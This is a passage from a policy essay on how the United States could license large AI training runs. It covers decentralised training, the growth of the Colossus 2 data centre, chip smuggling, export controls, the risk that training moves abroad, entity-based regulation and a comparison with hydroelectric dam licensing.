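
INTELLECT-1 was still very small. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data, and the developers used about a trillion tokens:

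6 × 10^10 weights × 10^12 tokens = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1/1,700 of the usual legal threshold. The early decentralised models also did worse on tests than other models of similar size, although Kryś and colleagues caution that the models' developers were mainly trying to show that the method worked.

Distributed training by one company weakens a licence only slightly, because there is still one applicant and the licence can count the compute at every site. The Commission failed to do the equivalent at Cushman, where it licensed 8.8 acres of federal land and left the dams and power plants without conditions. Inspections would cost more, because each site would need its own checks, but the sites would not be hard to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which would average more than 800 megawatts each.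 Epoch AI expects developers to expand single sites to several gigawatts first. However, Microsoft and Google were already building linked gigawatt-scale sites by the end of 2025, according to its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

If decentralised training ever produced a frontier model, licensing would fail, because there might be nobody to license or order to stop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. It also discusses the sceptic Mueller's view that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure.

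Mueller's argument is strong against a plan to control AI in general, but weaker against a licence that covers a few dozen enormous runs a year. The new techniques change where a developer can put its chips, but not how many it needs, and the richest companies can use them too to stay ahead. Congress could have the regulator report every year on the largest decentralised run, and reconsider the law if one came within a tenth of the threshold.

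### What stays physical

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. The table shows its growth, using estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and, for late 2026, from Epoch AI's wider database. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Date | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
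| February 2025 | Builders start clearing land | 0 | – |
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| Late 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | About $47 billion, if cost rose in line with power |

Nobody can hide a data center that needs more electricity than the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power use from the cooling equipment outside. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A government that could demand records from owners and power companies should be able to make more accurate estimates.

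A regulator would have plenty of time to notice a large site being built, but very little to notice a training run on it. Colossus 2 took 16 months to grow from bare land to 946 megawatts. A developer using the whole site at the working rate assumed earlier would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 47 hours, so a regulator that tried to spot unlicensed runs as they happened would usually be too late. It would need to know about each large site in advance, and the law would need to bar the operator from hosting a threshold-size run without a licence.

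A satellite image also cannot show what the chips are doing. A developer may use the same site to train one model and answer customers' questions with another. The site's owner may not be the developer. Anthropic and the software company Cursor, for example, both use Colossus 2. In November 2025, 13 large American sites had only about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI has since expanded its database to 99 sites, but it still has more trouble finding those below about 100 megawatts.

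Power connections help identify large sites, though some developers generate their own electricity. Cloud accounts are more informative, because a developer that rents chips has to tell the provider who is paying, how many chips it wants and for how long.

All these checks work best while AI progress depends on huge pretraining runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators can follow such runs by tracking scarce resources like chips and energy. If more progress came from methods that needed fewer chips and less energy, regulators would see less of it.

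### Controlling chips and cloud computing

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some through. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $34,000 each, that would be about 4,700 chips, so prosecutors probably catch only a small part of the trade.

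If 140,000 smuggled chips were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. Because of smuggling, a regulator cannot treat sales records as a complete list of who has chips. An American training licence would still have some use, since the developers it covers can buy chips legally.

Export controls could support a training licence by keeping chips away from developers outside its reach. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from April, would cancel existing licences to sell advanced chips to China and several other countries. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to send Congress each proposed new export licence at least 30 days before approving it.

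A foreign company can also rent chips without importing any, so cloud providers need to check their customers. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a Senate bill that lapsed, would have required chip sellers and cloud providers to record a foreign customer's name, internet address, ultimate owners and place of use. They would also have had to report transactions that might threaten national security.

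A training licence would require checks on American customers too. Before renting out enough chips for a threshold-size run, a provider could ask for a licence number and confirm it with the regulator, without needing to see the customer's data or model. However, each provider sees only the work on its own machines, so the regulator would have to combine reports from all of them. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with runs split between providers.

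The most ambitious attempt to combine these controls was the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it in its last week in office. It let close allies buy chips fairly freely, limited sales to most other countries, and kept the strictest controls for countries such as China.

The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, including fine-tuned versions. It applied to weights trained abroad if the data centre used chips subject to American export rules. A cloud provider that helped a company from outside the group of close allies train such a model was supposed to ask whether the company planned to export the model. If so, the provider or the company might need a licence.

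The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. It objected that the rule would burden companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The rule is useful as a draft, but nobody knows whether it would have worked. Its reception suggests that a control system that needs foreign governments' help should not start by ranking them.

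### Would a licence drive training abroad?

A power company that disliked the terms of a dam licence could build a steam plant instead. An AI developer could leave the country.

There is some evidence that developers look for easier rules. According to Epoch AI, xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that companies are planning gigawatt-scale sites in states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and less red tape.

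Moving a frontier site overseas is much harder than putting turbines in the next state. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States. To avoid a 90-day review, a developer would have to spend more than a year building a comparable site abroad, or find one to rent. Few countries have enough electricity for many such sites. Thirty gigawatts is about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. These countries could each host a few gigawatt-scale data centres, so they could attract individual developers but probably not the whole industry.

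China has abundant electricity but fewer good chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of the country's largest AI sites had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in June. At the working rate used earlier, the site could still reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. An American licence would not stop Chinese companies from training models above the American threshold, even if export controls kept them well behind the largest American runs.

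If the licence requirement covers only runs on American soil, an American company could avoid it by using a data centre elsewhere. Congress could instead require a licence for any run by an American company or its subsidiaries, wherever the chips are. Congress would have to say so clearly, because courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the country.

S. 5616 took another approach by covering models accessible to users in the United States. A foreign developer would have had to notify the government before deploying such a model, and the government could have blocked the deployment. This approach gives developers less reason to leave the country, since most of them want American customers. But it takes effect only after training and doesn't cover models that developers keep for internal use.

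Existing sites will not tie developers to the United States for long. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest site in 28 months will be 16 times as big as today's, and companies will choose where to build it under the rules in force at the time. Founders could also start new companies abroad. The claim that a licence would drive training overseas is therefore weak for the next year or two, but it could become true later if American reviews were slow and a friendly country offered cheap power with no licence.

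An international agreement would reduce this risk by requiring similar rules elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency to certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that pass. Many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment. This concentration gives the countries that control chip production a lot of leverage, though less over China, where Huawei makes its own chips.

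The Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909 offers a small precedent. It bars the United States and Canada from allowing certain dams that would raise the water level on the other side of the border unless a joint commission approves or the two governments make a special agreement. Each country can measure the water for itself, so violations are easy to detect. An AI agreement would need inspectors in data centres to give governments the same confidence, and most countries have been reluctant to let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites.

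### Regulating the company

Since models are easy to change and copy, some writers would regulate the companies that make them instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They leave open what the law would require of these developers, which could range from publishing information to constant supervision like that of a nuclear plant.

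They argue in part that compute thresholds miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini of 2024 could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although its training probably used well below 10^26 FLOP. A company may also create risks that do not come from any one model. It might fail to protect a powerful training method from spies, or to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might combine a highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it.

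Regulators also wouldn't have to define a "new model" if they regulated the company. Developers constantly fine-tune models and combine them with other software, so a rule that applies to each new model would lead to disputes about when one version ends and the next begins. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, and report major decisions as it makes them.

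Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as whole institutions because a mistake in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier.

The dam record supports licensing owners. FERC licensed each dam separately, the way drugs are approved, but a dam's safety depended heavily on its owner. After Boyce Hydro had failed for 14 years to fix the Edenville dam, FERC revoked the licence for that dam but left Boyce in charge of three others. A regulator that licensed owners could have considered whether Boyce should run any dams.

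A developer could split its spending among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They add that evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for well-known developers but less so for a new one with secretive investors.

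They worry more about missing dangerous models from companies below the spending limit, and admit they have no very good answer. The gap could be large. If a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $100 million, a company could do several a year and stay well under the limit. They do discuss a mixed version, in which training one model above a compute threshold would bring the whole company under the law.

An article in Lawfare reports that executive branch officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under government supervision. The article proposes that all frontier developers be required to follow the body's rules, with a right to appeal to the supervising agency and then to federal court. Such a body could easily hire experts, but it would be at greater risk of capture than an independent commission because its members would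 be regulating themselves.

### Choosing what to license

Congress could attach a licence to the training run, the developer, the data centre or the release. The table compares them.

| Licensed object | Visibility | Warning time | Later changes to the model | Burden on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Low from outside; good with inspections and cloud reports | Weeks or months if the developer applies; perhaps two days if it does not | Covered only if the licence includes them | Low with a high compute threshold |
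| Developer | High for established companies | Long, because duties apply before any particular run | Covered while the developer controls the model | Low with a high spending threshold |
| Data centre | High for large sites | A year or more for a new large site | Not covered | Indirect, through higher rents |
| Release | High for public releases; low for internal use | None before training | Covered only if major changes need fresh approval | High if small models also need approval |

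Licensing data centres would control the wrong thing, although a data-centre licence looks most like a dam licence. A dam's main effects follow from its design and location, whereas one data centre can host both a dangerous training run and a homework service for children. It would be enough to register the data centre and require its operator to report its chips and large customers, admit inspectors, and refuse to host unlicensed training runs at or above the size threshold.

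Licensing only releases would be simpler than licensing training runs. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier releases on unspecified criteria. A statute could at least make the criteria public. But a license required only at release would come too late to prevent theft during training or an accident in testing.

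Under the best arrangement, the developer would have permanent duties on security, staff and reporting, including for models below the compute threshold. It would also need approval for each large run, because supervising the company alone does not require the regulator's agreement before training continues. Publishing a model's weights would need a separate decision, because other people could then change the model without asking anyone.

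Small developers would mostly stay outside this system. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best available way to limit regulatory burden. Under a 10^26 FLOP threshold, a university that fine-tuned a published model would need no training licence if the law counted only the university's own compute. If the law added the original model's compute, the university might need a licence for a few hours' work on a handful of chips. Congress should therefore count the original compute only for the company that trained the model and others working with that company, and rely on the publication decision to address what strangers might do with the model.
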